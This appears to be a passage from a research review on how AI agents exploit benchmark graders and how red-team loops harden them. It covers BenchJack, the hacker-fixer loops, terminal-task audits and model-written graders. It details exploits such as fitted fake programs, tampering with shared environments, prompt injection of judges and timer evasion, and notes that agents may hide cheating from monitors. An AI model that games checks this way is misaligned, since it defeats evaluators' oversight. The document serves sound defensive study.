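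The tester also decides what the agent may see. A blind attacker gets only the task description and the working environment. A hinted attacker also gets descriptions of exploits that worked elsewhere. A source-aware attacker can read the grader's code but can't edit it. Zhong and colleagues consider the blind setting the realistic one, because an agent under evaluation or in training doesn't normally see the grader. They use source-aware attacks to find exploits that a stronger blind attacker might discover later. A model in long training may also find more exploits than a blind attacker, because it gets feedback from thousands of rewards and a blind attacker usually gets none.

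Attack success rate can be measured per attempt or per task. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of ten tasks and gets six confirmed illegitimate passes, spread over three tasks. Its attack success rate is 6/30, or 20%, per attempt and 3/10, or 30%, per task. Extra attempts can raise the per-task rate but not lower it, so that rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

The last part is a judge, usually a language model, that reads each passing run and decides whether the agent cheated or solved the task honestly.

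### How the judge can err

The results depend heavily on the judge that separates exploits from honest solutions. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of attacks by three models on command-line tasks. The attackers passed 4,848 times, and the judge classified 1,216 of those passes as honest solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of these, or 48% of its passes, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting every pass as an exploit would have nearly doubled Claude's exploit total.

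If the judge labels honest work as an exploit, the grader looks worse than it is. People checked the first 49 environments in which the judge had confirmed an exploit and found no mistakes. The judge can also label an exploit as honest work, which hides a defect in the grader. The papers report no similar check of the 1,216 runs it labeled honest, so the number of exploits it missed is unknown.

The judge may also rely heavily on what the agent writes about its own actions. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, the model caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it saw just the commands and their output. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the honest runs included the agent's reasoning in both cases. Still, red-team agents often say openly that they are cheating,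 which a model that learned to cheat in training may not do.

Long runs have to be shortened for the judge. In the terminal-task audit, the judge received as much of the beginning of the run as would fit, so it could miss an exploit near the end. When repairing graders, Zeng and colleagues gave their judge a summary of the attack and the last 3,000 characters of the grader's output, and told it to trust that output over the agent's account.

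Running the submission can settle some cases without a judge. Rajan attacked 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and compared each passing patch with the reference, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. The attacker passed 14 tasks, but on three of them only with the reference fix. Removing those three tasks lowered the share with an exploit from 28.6% to 22.4%. Because some differences in behavior are harmless, Rajan also counted only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, which lowered the share to 8.2%.

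*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts, such as a hidden solution, in the tasks and records whether the agent uses them, instead of relying on a judge. The record is reliable but covers only the planted shortcuts, so it measures how readily an agent cheats and can't reveal unknown defects in the grader. The benchmark uses Terminal-Bench 2.1 because that version, which revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review, should contain fewer unplanned exploits.

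### BenchJack and flaws that affect every task

BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, attacks a whole benchmark at once. It guides a coding agent through three stages.

The agent first finds the program that starts the benchmark's evaluation, the scoring code, the task files, and every point where something the agent under test controls reaches the grader. It then scans for eight classes of flaw and records where each flaw is and which tasks it affects.

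| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | A model judge can read the agent's answer as instructions |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right text |
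| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some route to a pass skips the check |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require |

In the last stage, the coding agent builds an exploit, runs it and improves it until the score stops rising. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point, with the benchmark's default agent or a minimal one. It may not change any files before the evaluation starts, and it may use only information and actions available to a model during the test. Without these rules, BenchJack could edit the score directly, which would not test the grader.

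Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. BenchJack built a working exploit for each benchmark, and nine of the exploits passed about 90% or more of the tasks without solving any. The tenth, for AgentBench, a collection of quite different tasks, passed 300 of 903.

These exploits are scripts with a stand-in for the model, so they show how a grader can be passed, but not whether a model would think of the exploit by itself. The WebArena exploit also seems to break the rules, because some tasks use a model judge, and the stand-in answered the calls meant for the judge as well as those meant for the agent. A real agent could not do that, but it might still have passed many of the same tasks, because the exploit also gave it the reference answers.

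Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, fifty flaws that each affect one task expose at most 10% of the score, while one shared flaw can expose all of it. SWE-bench Verified has a shared flaw because it runs its tests in the same container as the agent's patch. A patch can therefore add code that the test program loads and that changes the reported results. BenchJack submitted the same patch for all 500 tasks and passed every one. The number of flaws is thus a poor guide to how far a benchmark's scores can be trusted, and designers should fix shared flaws first.

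### The audit of 1,860 terminal tasks

Bercovich and colleagues looked for exploits one task at a time in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attack the tasks blind. The first stage took more than 40,000 attempts, or about 22 per task. Tasks with at least one apparent exploit went through a second, more thorough round of attacks. The attacks produced 3,632 confirmed illegitimate passes.

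In 62% of these runs, the agent submitted a program that passed every test without doing the task. Such a program resembles the placeholder probe, except that the agent fitted it to the task's tests. One task was to write a script that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports their health. The agent's script ignored the data and guessed each disk's condition from the file name. In other runs, agents made up the expected output, read the answers or the grader's code, or replaced a system tool that the grader relied on.

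Many tasks have more than one exploit, so blocking one still leaves others. In one task, the agent has to install a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Agents passed it using fake packages, a fake process, or a fake version of the tool that reports the screen sizes.

Three papers by overlapping teams report this audit, and their counts of hackable tasks, meaning tasks with at least one confirmed exploit, differ.

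| Paper | Tasks audited | Hackable tasks | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 | 47 of 89 |

The totals for audited tasks differ because the benchmarks overlap and the figure of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice. The June and October papers both report 238 hackable tasks in SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, so the whole increase in hackable tasks is in the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rises from 85 to 171. Both papers report the same three models and the same 3,632 passes, and neither explains how those passes came to cover 86 more tasks.

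The two counts are 17% and 22% of the 1,860 tasks in the whole audit, so the disagreement matters little there. They are 15% and 53% for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where quoting either figure alone would be misleading.

Showing that an agent can cheat on a task reveals little about how often ordinary agents do. Rajan provides some evidence on this from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. An attacker told to cheat found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Of 1,344 passing patches from the five leading models with public results, a series of model reviews confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The gap is large, although both figures are lower bounds and the first counts tasks while the second counts patches.

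### Repair followed by renewed attack

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found. Almost all the original exploits failed when rerun on the patched benchmarks, but BenchJack often succeeded when it attacked those benchmarks again. The table shows seven of the ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the first exploit | Tasks passed by a new exploit after the patch |
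|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |

A tester who had only rerun the old exploits would have thought that nearly all the benchmarks were repaired.

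Most of the failed patches were attempts to fix a bad design with extra checks. On FrontierSWE, the grader runs after the agent in the same environment, so the agent can alter that environment before grading. The patch blocked particular ways of doing this, but BenchJack found others. On MLE-bench, whose tasks come from public machine-learning contests, the patch removed the hidden answers from the agent's container. But the contests' original data is still on the internet, and an agent can use it to work out the answers.

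Only one MLE-bench task resisted the second attack, and its patch would also deny a gold medal to an honest agent with perfect answers. The patch changed the rule for gold from a score of "at least" the threshold to a score "above" it. The exploit submitted perfect answers and scored 1.0, which is exactly the threshold, so it got silver.

OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, includes some impossible tasks that the agent is supposed to identify as impossible. The first version passed any agent that immediately declared such a task impossible. A patch required at least three other actions first, but a new exploit met that requirement with three actions that do nothing. As with the refusals in τ-bench, a pass doesn't show that the agent looked into the request.

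Wang and colleagues continued for three rounds on the four better-designed benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of hackable tasks fell in every round and ended below 10% on all four. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits.

### A loop that blocked every attack and every honest solution

Zhong and colleagues automated this alternation as the hacker-fixer loop. A model called the hacker attacks the grader, and a second model, the fixer, changes the grader to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the loop undoes the change and the fixer tries again. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

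They tested the loop on KernelBench, in which agents write programs for graphics processors. The grader checks that the program's output is correct and measures how much faster it runs than a reference program. Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. Two stronger models then attacked the result blind. An attack counted as successful if the grader reported a speedup of at least 12-fold.

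| Share of attempts that pass | Original grader | Grader from the loop | After a further correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack with hints | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack without hints | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, attack without hints | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest solution | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, honest solution | 90% | 0% | 92% |

The grader the loop produced rejected every attack, but also every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference solution as the solver instead of a model. The reference doesn't use the standard way of loading custom graphics code, which is shown in the task's instructions. So when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, the reference still passed.

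They corrected these false rejects afterwards by showing the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asking for the smallest change that would let it pass. With this correction, later versions of the grader accepted the honest solutions again and still rejected all the attacks. On a version from the middle of the loop, however, the same kind of correction raised Gemini's success rate without hints from 0% to 61%, so a grader corrected for false rejects needs a new round of attacks.

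Zhong and colleagues measured the zeros in the last column on only one task, multiplying square matrices, because all the tasks they hardened share the same grader. They also collected the attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the grader. They argue that a blind attacker would have submitted the same programs each time. That is reasonable for a single evaluation, but a model in training would learn from its failures. Each of the unhinted zeros comes from 49 attempts, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 7%.

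The results were more modest on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a model served as the solver. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro faked success in 17% of attempts, down from 39%, but honest passes also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, the agent has to repair a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a check of the program's intermediate calculations, which stopped agents from faking success but also rejected honest repairs that used a slightly different method.

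Letting the hacker read the grader helped it find exploits that blind attackers missed. On another KernelBench task, the source-aware hacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 blind attempts on that task found this exploit, although it doesn't require access to the source. On Terminal-Bench, a loop with a blind hacker made the grader slightly weaker against hinted attacks, raising their success rate from 43% to 51%.

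### Isolating the grader and checking the repairs

Zeng and colleagues made two main changes to the loop. Before it starts, they move the grader into a separate, clean container and copy in only the files it needs. They identify these files by running the reference solution and recording what it changes. An agent can then no longer replace the grader's tools or rewrite its results directly. It can still attack through the copied files, so the fixer may shorten the list of files as well as change the grader.

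They also replaced the single honest attempt with three checks, all of which a repair must pass:

- A model reviews the change and rejects it if it weakens a real check, hides the tests or alters what the task requires.
- The grader runs on a collection of known honest solutions and must pass every one.
- A model solves the task from scratch without seeing the reference or the grader, and must also pass.

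The last check catches mistakes that the collection of known solutions misses. In one task, the agent writes a command-line program that classifies images. A repair worked with all 11 known solutions, but the new solver had put part of its program in a file that was missing from the repaired list. The fixer added the file to the list and kept its new defences, and the second version passed the check.

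Running these solutions is important because models are poor judges of repairs. Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, and 62% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution. A model judge then decided which tests blocked their exploits. Execution could settle 61 of its positive verdicts, and only 31 of those were right. In one run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

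Zeng and colleagues ran their loop for up to 15 rounds with GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model. Three stronger models then attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each setting. The table shows the share of tasks where at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and setting | Original | Isolated grader | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no hints | 87.3% | 47.1% | 17.6% |
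| Claude Opus 5, hints | 100% | 27.5% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, source in view | 100% | 99.0% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, honest solution | 96.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no hints | 68.6% | 31.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hints | 99.0% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, source in view | 98.0% | 96.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, honest solution | 97.1% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 37.3% | 28.4% | 12.7% |
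| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hints | 46.1% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, source in view | 95.1% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest solution | 89.2% | 92.2% | 87.3% |

The original rates don't measure how common exploits are in Terminal-Bench, because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged all the attacks, including its own.

Isolation alone removed most of the hinted exploits. All eight hints describe ways to tamper with an environment that the agent and grader share, and isolation removes that environment. This is probably why the hints helped the attackers before isolation but hindered them afterward.

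Isolation gave almost no protection against an attacker that could read the grader, and the loop gave only a little more. Claude Opus 5 still found an exploit for 71.6% of the tasks. Its success rate per attempt was 63.1%, so it succeeded in about 88% of attempts on the tasks it could still exploit. The defects in those tasks remain easy to exploit, and most blind attacks fail because the attacker can't see them. This is weak protection for a public benchmark, because anyone can read its grading code and a model may have seen it in training.

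More rounds help, but with diminishing returns against blind attacks. Claude's success rate without hints was 19.6% after five rounds and 17.6% after fifteen. When Claude could see the source, its success rate fell from 79.4% to 71.6% over the same rounds, so a longer loop might close more gaps. When Zeng and colleagues hid the source from the hacker inside the loop, Claude's final source-aware success rate was 96.1%. Dropping all three checks lowered that rate to 64.7%, but honest solutions then passed on only 73.5% of tasks.

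The loop was less effective on 155 SETA tasks, where Claude still exploited 50.3% without hints and 86.5% when it could see the source. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Claude's success rate without hints fell from 98.1% to zero, as in the June study, but it exploited 88.7% when it could see the source. Zhong and colleagues had tested their final KernelBench grader only against attackers that could not see the source, so that grader may have a similar weakness.

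### Cost and the attacker's skill

A red-team attack costs only a little more than a no-op, and most benchmark makers can afford one. Rajan's attack on 50 SWE-bench tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.43 in model calls, or about three cents per task. The full loop by Zeng and colleagues cost an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, not counting some of the calls for judging and review. Zhong and colleagues estimate that their experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

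The result depends heavily on which model attacks. With the same prompt and 49 SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for an average of 57.8% over three runs. If only differences on inputs from the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. Both models saw part of the reference fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate dropped from 57.8% to 32.0%.

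An attack success rate therefore depends on both the grader and the attacker. A benchmark maker who publishes one should name the attacking model and state what it had access to and how many attempts it had. The figure will go out of date when a stronger model appears.

### What "no exploit found" means

Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs, and for 35 different tasks overall. In each run, it failed to exploit six or seven tasks that it exploited in another. One failed run is therefore not good evidence that a task is safe, even from the same attacker with the same instructions.

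Zeng and colleagues label a task "robust" when the grader has been repaired at least once and the hacker then fails three times. In one KernelBench task, the agent has to write a fast program that averages numbers. The hacker found a series of exploits that gave correct results during the checks but did less work while being timed. After five repairs it found no more, and the loop stopped. Claude Opus 5 then found another, which moved the work to a part of the computer that the timer didn't measure. The researchers say that "robust" describes only how the loop ended.

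Some exploits can't be blocked by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the task needs a different environment.

A red-team agent can also fail because it looks for the wrong kind of defect. Rajan had an agent attack TB-Science, the set of scientific tasks. He told it to work out how the grader operates, build a substitute grader to practise on and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. The agent had one attempt of up to an hour per task and passed none of the 61 tasks it finished.

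Rajan then altered the reference outputs of 40 tasks, for example by scaling the numbers, adding noise or shuffling the rows, and found that five of the graders accepted clearly wrong results. The red-team agent had finished four of those five tasks and scored zero on all four. One of the five graders checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it passed a table in which the main results were missing. Another passed a map of a physical property with every value multiplied by 1.34. An attacker can hardly exploit this second defect without producing a nearly correct map, which means doing most of the task, but an honest agent with a scaling error in its program could pass by accident.

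## Probes inside systems that write their own graders

Reinforcement learning for agents can use tens of thousands of tasks, and every task needs a grader. People can't write that many, so developers have language models write the whole task, including the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the grader. The pipeline then runs probes on each new task as a filter and discards the task if a verdict is wrong, usually without a person checking whether the grader or the probe was at fault.

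### How a model writes a whole task

*LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses five agents to build command-line tasks. The first turns a rough idea into an instruction with exact file paths and output formats. The others build the container, write a script that solves the task, write the tests, and set limits on time and memory. Each agent can read what the earlier ones produced, so the tests don't look for files that don't exist. But the agent that writes the tests has also seen the solution, and Peng and colleagues warn that its tests can easily fit that solution too closely and reject other correct ones.

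*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from tasks that already work. A model adds steps to a task's reference solution, then changes the environment, the grader and the instruction to match. Accepted tasks become the starting points for the next round. Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 new tasks from 639 old ones, at about five cents each.

In a three-round comparison, 74.1% of candidate tasks passed validation when the model wrote the solution first, against 55.0% when it wrote the instruction first. Writing the solution first makes the parts of a task agree with each other more often, but it doesn't make the grader more accurate, because a grader written to match a solution will usually pass it whether or not the solution is right.

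### What each pipeline requires

The most basic check on a generated grader is whether it runs, though a grader can run without errors and still give the wrong verdict every time. In *SCALECUA* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate a computer, 94.5% of the generated graders were executable. The figure was 32.2 percentage points lower without the model that reviews the graders.

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the reference solution to get full marks. Its acceptance procedure never runs the grader on the untouched starting state, so a grader that passes everything would meet this requirement. Li and colleagues run the reference solution in a fresh container and also require that the agent be able to learn, from the instruction or the files, every requirement the grader checks. They have the model list the shortcuts that the grader must reject, and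 they audit each task for shortcuts and leaked answers.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) applies the fail-then-pass condition, which rejects any grader that passes a no-op. Peng and colleagues have the agent attack its own tests. For each check, the agent simulates a lazy student who submits an empty file, wrong data or a hard-coded answer, and strengthens the check if any of these pass. It then simulates an expert who solves the task another way, and loosens the check if it rejects that solution. The stage ends by verifying only that the test files exist, so nothing outside the agent confirms that it carried out the attack.

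| Pipeline | What the grader must pass | What the grader must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Reference solution | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues | Reference solution | Nothing by rule, but an audit looks for shortcuts |
| *CLI-Universe* | Reference solution | Untouched starting state |
| Peng and colleagues | A different correct solution, simulated | Empty, wrong and hard-coded output, simulated |

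The published rejection rates are high, but they include candidates rejected for reasons other than the probes. Wu and colleagues compared four methods of choosing what to generate, and each method needed 194 to 210 task folders to yield 100 accepted tasks. Li and colleagues rejected 18.5% to 25.5% of candidates per round. *CLI-Universe* kept only 33.6%, but its filters also discard unclear plans and containers that don't start.

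Running the reference solution can't reveal a requirement that the grader doesn't check, because the reference meets that requirement. This gap may be large. By Li and colleagues' own measure, the median task's grader covered 42% of the instruction's requirements in the first round and 57% in the last. A near-miss submission that skipped an unchecked requirement would expose the gap.

A filter can also favour bad graders. In *CLI-Universe*, the agent that writes the reference solution gets a hint. To remove easy tasks, the pipeline keeps a task only if another agent fails it without the hint. But that agent can also fail because the tests require something that only the hint reveals, such as the name of an output file, so the filter keeps tasks with this fault and removes easy tasks that are sound.

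A low pass rate doesn't prove that a task is hard, because the grader may be rejecting correct work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of Li and colleagues' first-round tasks within four attempts but only 2.5% of those in the last round, while the median number of checks per grader rose from 17 to 57. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to difficulty, and the partial scores mostly support that explanation. A correct solution that failed one bad check would normally still meet at least three quarters of the checks, but only 1.2% of failed attempts in the last round did. In the first round 86.4% did, so bad checks could explain more of the failures there.

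### Model-written graders on the simplest probes

Most pipelines come with a report of what they discarded, which is little help in judging the graders they kept. Zhang and colleagues measured the graders directly. They had coding agents write graders without seeing the reference solution, as in the damaged-plate task. All eight agents, including Veritas, used the model GLM-5.2 and covered 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table also includes Claude Code with the instructions that Veritas adds. A missing verdict counts as wrong.

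| Agent that wrote the grader | No-op rejected | Cut or corrupted work rejected | Reference accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 64% | 63% | 39% |
| Gemini CLI | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| Terminus 2 | 73% | 70% | 30% |
| Hermes | 82% | 73% | 30% |
| Claude Code | 82% | 79% | 42% |
| Codex | 94% | 91% | 36% |
| OpenCode | 94% | 89% | 36% |
| Veritas | 97% | 89% | 45% |
| Claude Code with Veritas's instructions | 100% | 94% | 52% |

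The weak no-op results are mostly due to missing graders. The pi agent's graders gave no verdict on 67 of 189 submissions, or 35%, which is almost exactly the share of no-ops they failed to reject. When they did give a verdict, they agreed with the official tests better than any other agent's graders did.

Veritas's graders passed 15 of the 33 reference solutions. They left only 7 submissions of any kind without a verdict, so they rejected at least 11 correct solutions. Missing verdicts therefore can't explain the low pass rates on reference solutions. A pipeline that tested graders only with a no-op submission would have kept nearly all of these graders.

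*VerifierBench* (2026) reports the same pattern across 36 combinations of model and settings. In the cases it analysed, most false rejects came from graders that reject every submission for their task. Testing such a grader on one correct solution would reveal the fault, but an agent that writes a grader for a new task may not have a correct solution.

*CLI-Universe* reports a much better result. Its test-writing agent wrote tests for tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and the official solutions passed them on 91% of the tasks sampled. The tasks and models differ from those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and the *CLI-Universe* agent normally receives a description of what to validate, which is easier than working from the task alone.

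In one Terminal-Bench task, two model-written graders were too strict. The agent gets 11 protein sequences with certain positions marked and has to mark the matching positions in six more. The two graders, written by different models in their makers' own coding agents, each required an exact match to an answer the model had guessed. Both guesses were wrong, so both graders rejected the reference solution. Veritas's graders checked the format and required every marked position to hold a cysteine, the amino acid marked in all the examples. They judged all seven submissions correctly, but the six wrong ones had a missing or damaged answer file. A correctly formatted answer that marked the wrong cysteines would probably have passed.

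### One repair, and a probe that didn't earn its place

The figures in the table already include one automatic repair attempt. After an agent writes a grader, the pipeline runs it on the untouched container. If the grader crashes or passes the container, the agent gets its instructions again with the error attached. The new grader replaces the old one only if it gets through the same check. Otherwise the pipeline delivers the faulty original. This check can catch a lenient grader but not an overly strict one, because the pipeline has no correct solution to run.

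Zhang and colleagues also tried testing each new grader on synthetic wrong submissions, one of the changes they considered in the last 7 of 32 rounds of improving Veritas. They adopted a change only if it produced a statistically significant gain in agreement with the official verdicts and a second run confirmed the gain. None of the changes in those seven rounds met both requirements.

This result is weak evidence against the probes. The published summary of the rounds gives the decision but not the size of the effect, and a modest gain would have been hard to detect because two runs of the same Claude Code setup on τ²-bench differed by 0.083 in kappa, the measure of agreement. The standard for accepting a change had also risen since the first 11 rounds, when a change needed only a positive average gain with no benchmark getting worse. Both of the general writing principles that the process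 added to Veritas came from those 11 rounds.

These graders also mostly err by rejecting correct work, which wrong submissions can't reveal. To address this, one of the two principles that Zhang and colleagues kept is that the agent should use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong. Synthetic wrong submissions didn't bring a large enough gain to pass the researchers' test, so a designer shouldn't expect such probes to fix a grader that is too strict.

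### Mutants as a reward for writing tests

Mutants can also train a model to write better tests. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, give a model a correct Python function and have it write tests one at a time. Each test earns a reward for the mutants that it kills and no earlier test has killed:

reward for a new test ∝ sum of the weights of newly killed mutants

A test that kills no new mutants receives a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer. A test that fails on the correct function receives a larger penalty and ends the attempt.

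One function in the evaluation checks whether rotating a list can sort it. A mutant of this function doesn't check rotation by one place. The earlier model, CodeRM-8B, wrote longer tests that needed either no rotation or a rotation by two or more places, and the mutant passed them all. The trained model wrote a test with the list [2, 1], which needs a rotation by exactly one place, and the mutant failed it.

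On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the trained model's tests killed 74.0% of mutants, compared with 45.5% for CodeRM-8B. The practical gain was smaller. When the tests were used to choose the best of ten candidate programs, the chosen program was correct for 48.8% of problems instead of 45.7%, a difference of five out of HumanEval's 164 problems. The known correct program passed the tests only 74.9% of the time, so the model still writes many tests that reject correct work.

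*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the whole suite at once. Most of the reward is the mutation score, and a smaller part is the share of tests that the correct program passes. A suite earns a bonus unless another suite in its group of eight kills more mutants without using more tests, or uses fewer tests without killing fewer mutants. Each test also earns credit for the mutants it is the first to kill. On the UnLeakedTestBench benchmark, the model killed 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, while the MIST-RL method killed 31.3% with 4.67. An untrained model almost seven times as large killed 30.5%.

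Both methods start from a program assumed to be correct. If that program contains a bug, a test that exposes it loses reward, so training favours tests that accept the bug. Graders for agents' tasks also often have to be written before anyone has a correct solution.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, work under more realistic conditions. For each bug report from SWE-bench Verified, the agent writes both a patch and a test, without seeing the official tests. Fixed operators and a separate model then make altered copies of the patch. The official tests decide which copies are wrong, and the training program discards any that pass, so it never rewards the agent for rejecting a patch that the official tests accept. Wrong patches from the agent's other attempts at the same bug join the set. The reward for the test is:

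share of wrong patches detected + 0.5 if it detects all of them − penalty

The penalty is 0.5 if the test passes the agent's own wrong patch and 0.25 if it fails the agent's own correct one. A test that detects three of four wrong patches but passes the agent's own wrong patch earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A correct patch earns 3 points, more than the other parts of the reward can offset, so the agent can't make up for a bad patch by writing good tests.

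The agent fixed 43.0% of 270 bugs left out of training on its first try, up from 35.2%. Of the patches that passed its tests, 41.7% were correct, up from 26.8%, though most were still wrong. Training with a reward only for correct patches raised the two figures to 39.6% and 28.5%, so the tests improved almost entirely because of the reward for testing.

The tests work best on the kinds of error the agent trained on.

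| Source of the wrong patches | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Operators used in training | 91% |
| Operators left out of training | 84% |
| A model left out of training | 79% |
| Natural mistakes from independent sources | 74% |

A developer who reported only the first row would overstate how well the tests handle ordinary mistakes. The trained agent's tests also accepted only 78% of correct patches that differ from the reference. In a separate experiment, penalising the individual checks that reject such patches raised the acceptance rate to 84%.

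### When one author writes everything

If the same model writes the reference solution, the grader and the probes, one misreading can affect all three. For example, in an airline task from τ²-bench, a customer with silver membership books a basic-economy flight and asks to use her full free baggage allowance, which is one bag under the airline's policy. Claude Code, which had to write a grader without seeing the policy, looked through the existing bookings, found no bags on any basic-economy flight, and concluded that the allowance was zero. Its grader therefore rejected a correct booking with one bag.

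In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the official verdict exposed this mistake. If Claude Code had also written the reference solution and the probes, the reference would have booked no bags and passed, and the no-op would have failed. A booking with one bag would have looked like a near-miss, and the grader would have rejected it as expected. The task would have passed every filter, and training on it would have penalised agents for following the policy.

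Studies of agents that check their own work give some idea of how common such shared mistakes are. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) had a model sort an agent's failed attempts by cause. In 42.2% of them, the agent had skipped part of the instruction, and its own tests passed because they skipped it too. In another 29.5%, it had tried only a few easy cases. Mohsin and colleagues had an agent review its patches up to three times. It left the code unchanged in 78% to 85% of the reviews and fixed 36.8% of the bugs, slightly fewer than the 37.8% fixed in a single attempt without reviews.

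One remedy is to have separate agents write the tests and the solution. In *CLI-Universe*, neither agent can see the other's output, so the solution can't deliberately exploit a gap in the tests, and the tests can't copy a quirk of the solution. A passing solution is therefore stronger evidence than in a pipeline where one is derived from the other. But both agents work from the same plan, so a mistake in the plan reaches both. Hiding the grader also helps after a repair, as it did in the hardening loop when a fresh solver exposed a false reject.

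Using different models should make shared mistakes less likely, but model-written solutions can still give the same wrong answer, as they did on the contest problems. Mechanical operators don't depend on a model to choose the mistakes, but they cover few kinds of mistake. Mohsin and colleagues found that training with operators alone produced worse patches and tests than training with both operators and a separate model. Neither source of mutants helps if the reference is wrong, because the tester judges the mutants against it.

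Information from outside the model can correct the misreading itself. When Claude Code could search Veritas's library of rules, it found one from another airline task that linked the bag allowance to membership. It inferred that this customer gets one bag, and its new grader accepted the booking. Across τ²-bench, removing the library lowered Veritas's agreement with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.47. The airline rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller where nobody has written down the rules.

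## What share of defects each probe finds

Nobody knows how many defects any grader in real use has, so the published share that a probe finds is a share of the defects that some set of methods found. A reported share of 40% can fall when a later method finds more defects.

Zhang and colleagues ran a no-op and a one-line deletion on the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks with stable verdicts, and neither probe exposed a defect. But UTBoost had found 26 weak tasks among the benchmark's 500. If those were spread evenly, about seven would be among the 138. Without UTBoost's result, a tester would have had no sign that the two probes had missed anything.

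### The 57 weak tasks in τ²-bench

The best available figures come from τ²-bench, because Zhang and colleagues ran both the no-op and a set of near-misses on the same 146 tasks. The grader wrongly accepted at least one of these probes on 57 tasks.

| Probe that exposes the task | Tasks | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| No-op, which passes the database comparison | 24 | 42% |
| Near-misses, where the no-op fails | 33 | 58% |

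The no-op gets full marks on 23 of the 24 tasks, or 40% of the 57.

The two shares add up to 100% only because the 57 tasks are the ones these probes exposed. The other 89 tasks could have defects that neither probe can detect. For example, no task in τ²-bench counts the instructions for a model judge towards the score, so an agent that makes the right database changes and then tells the customer something false could still pass.

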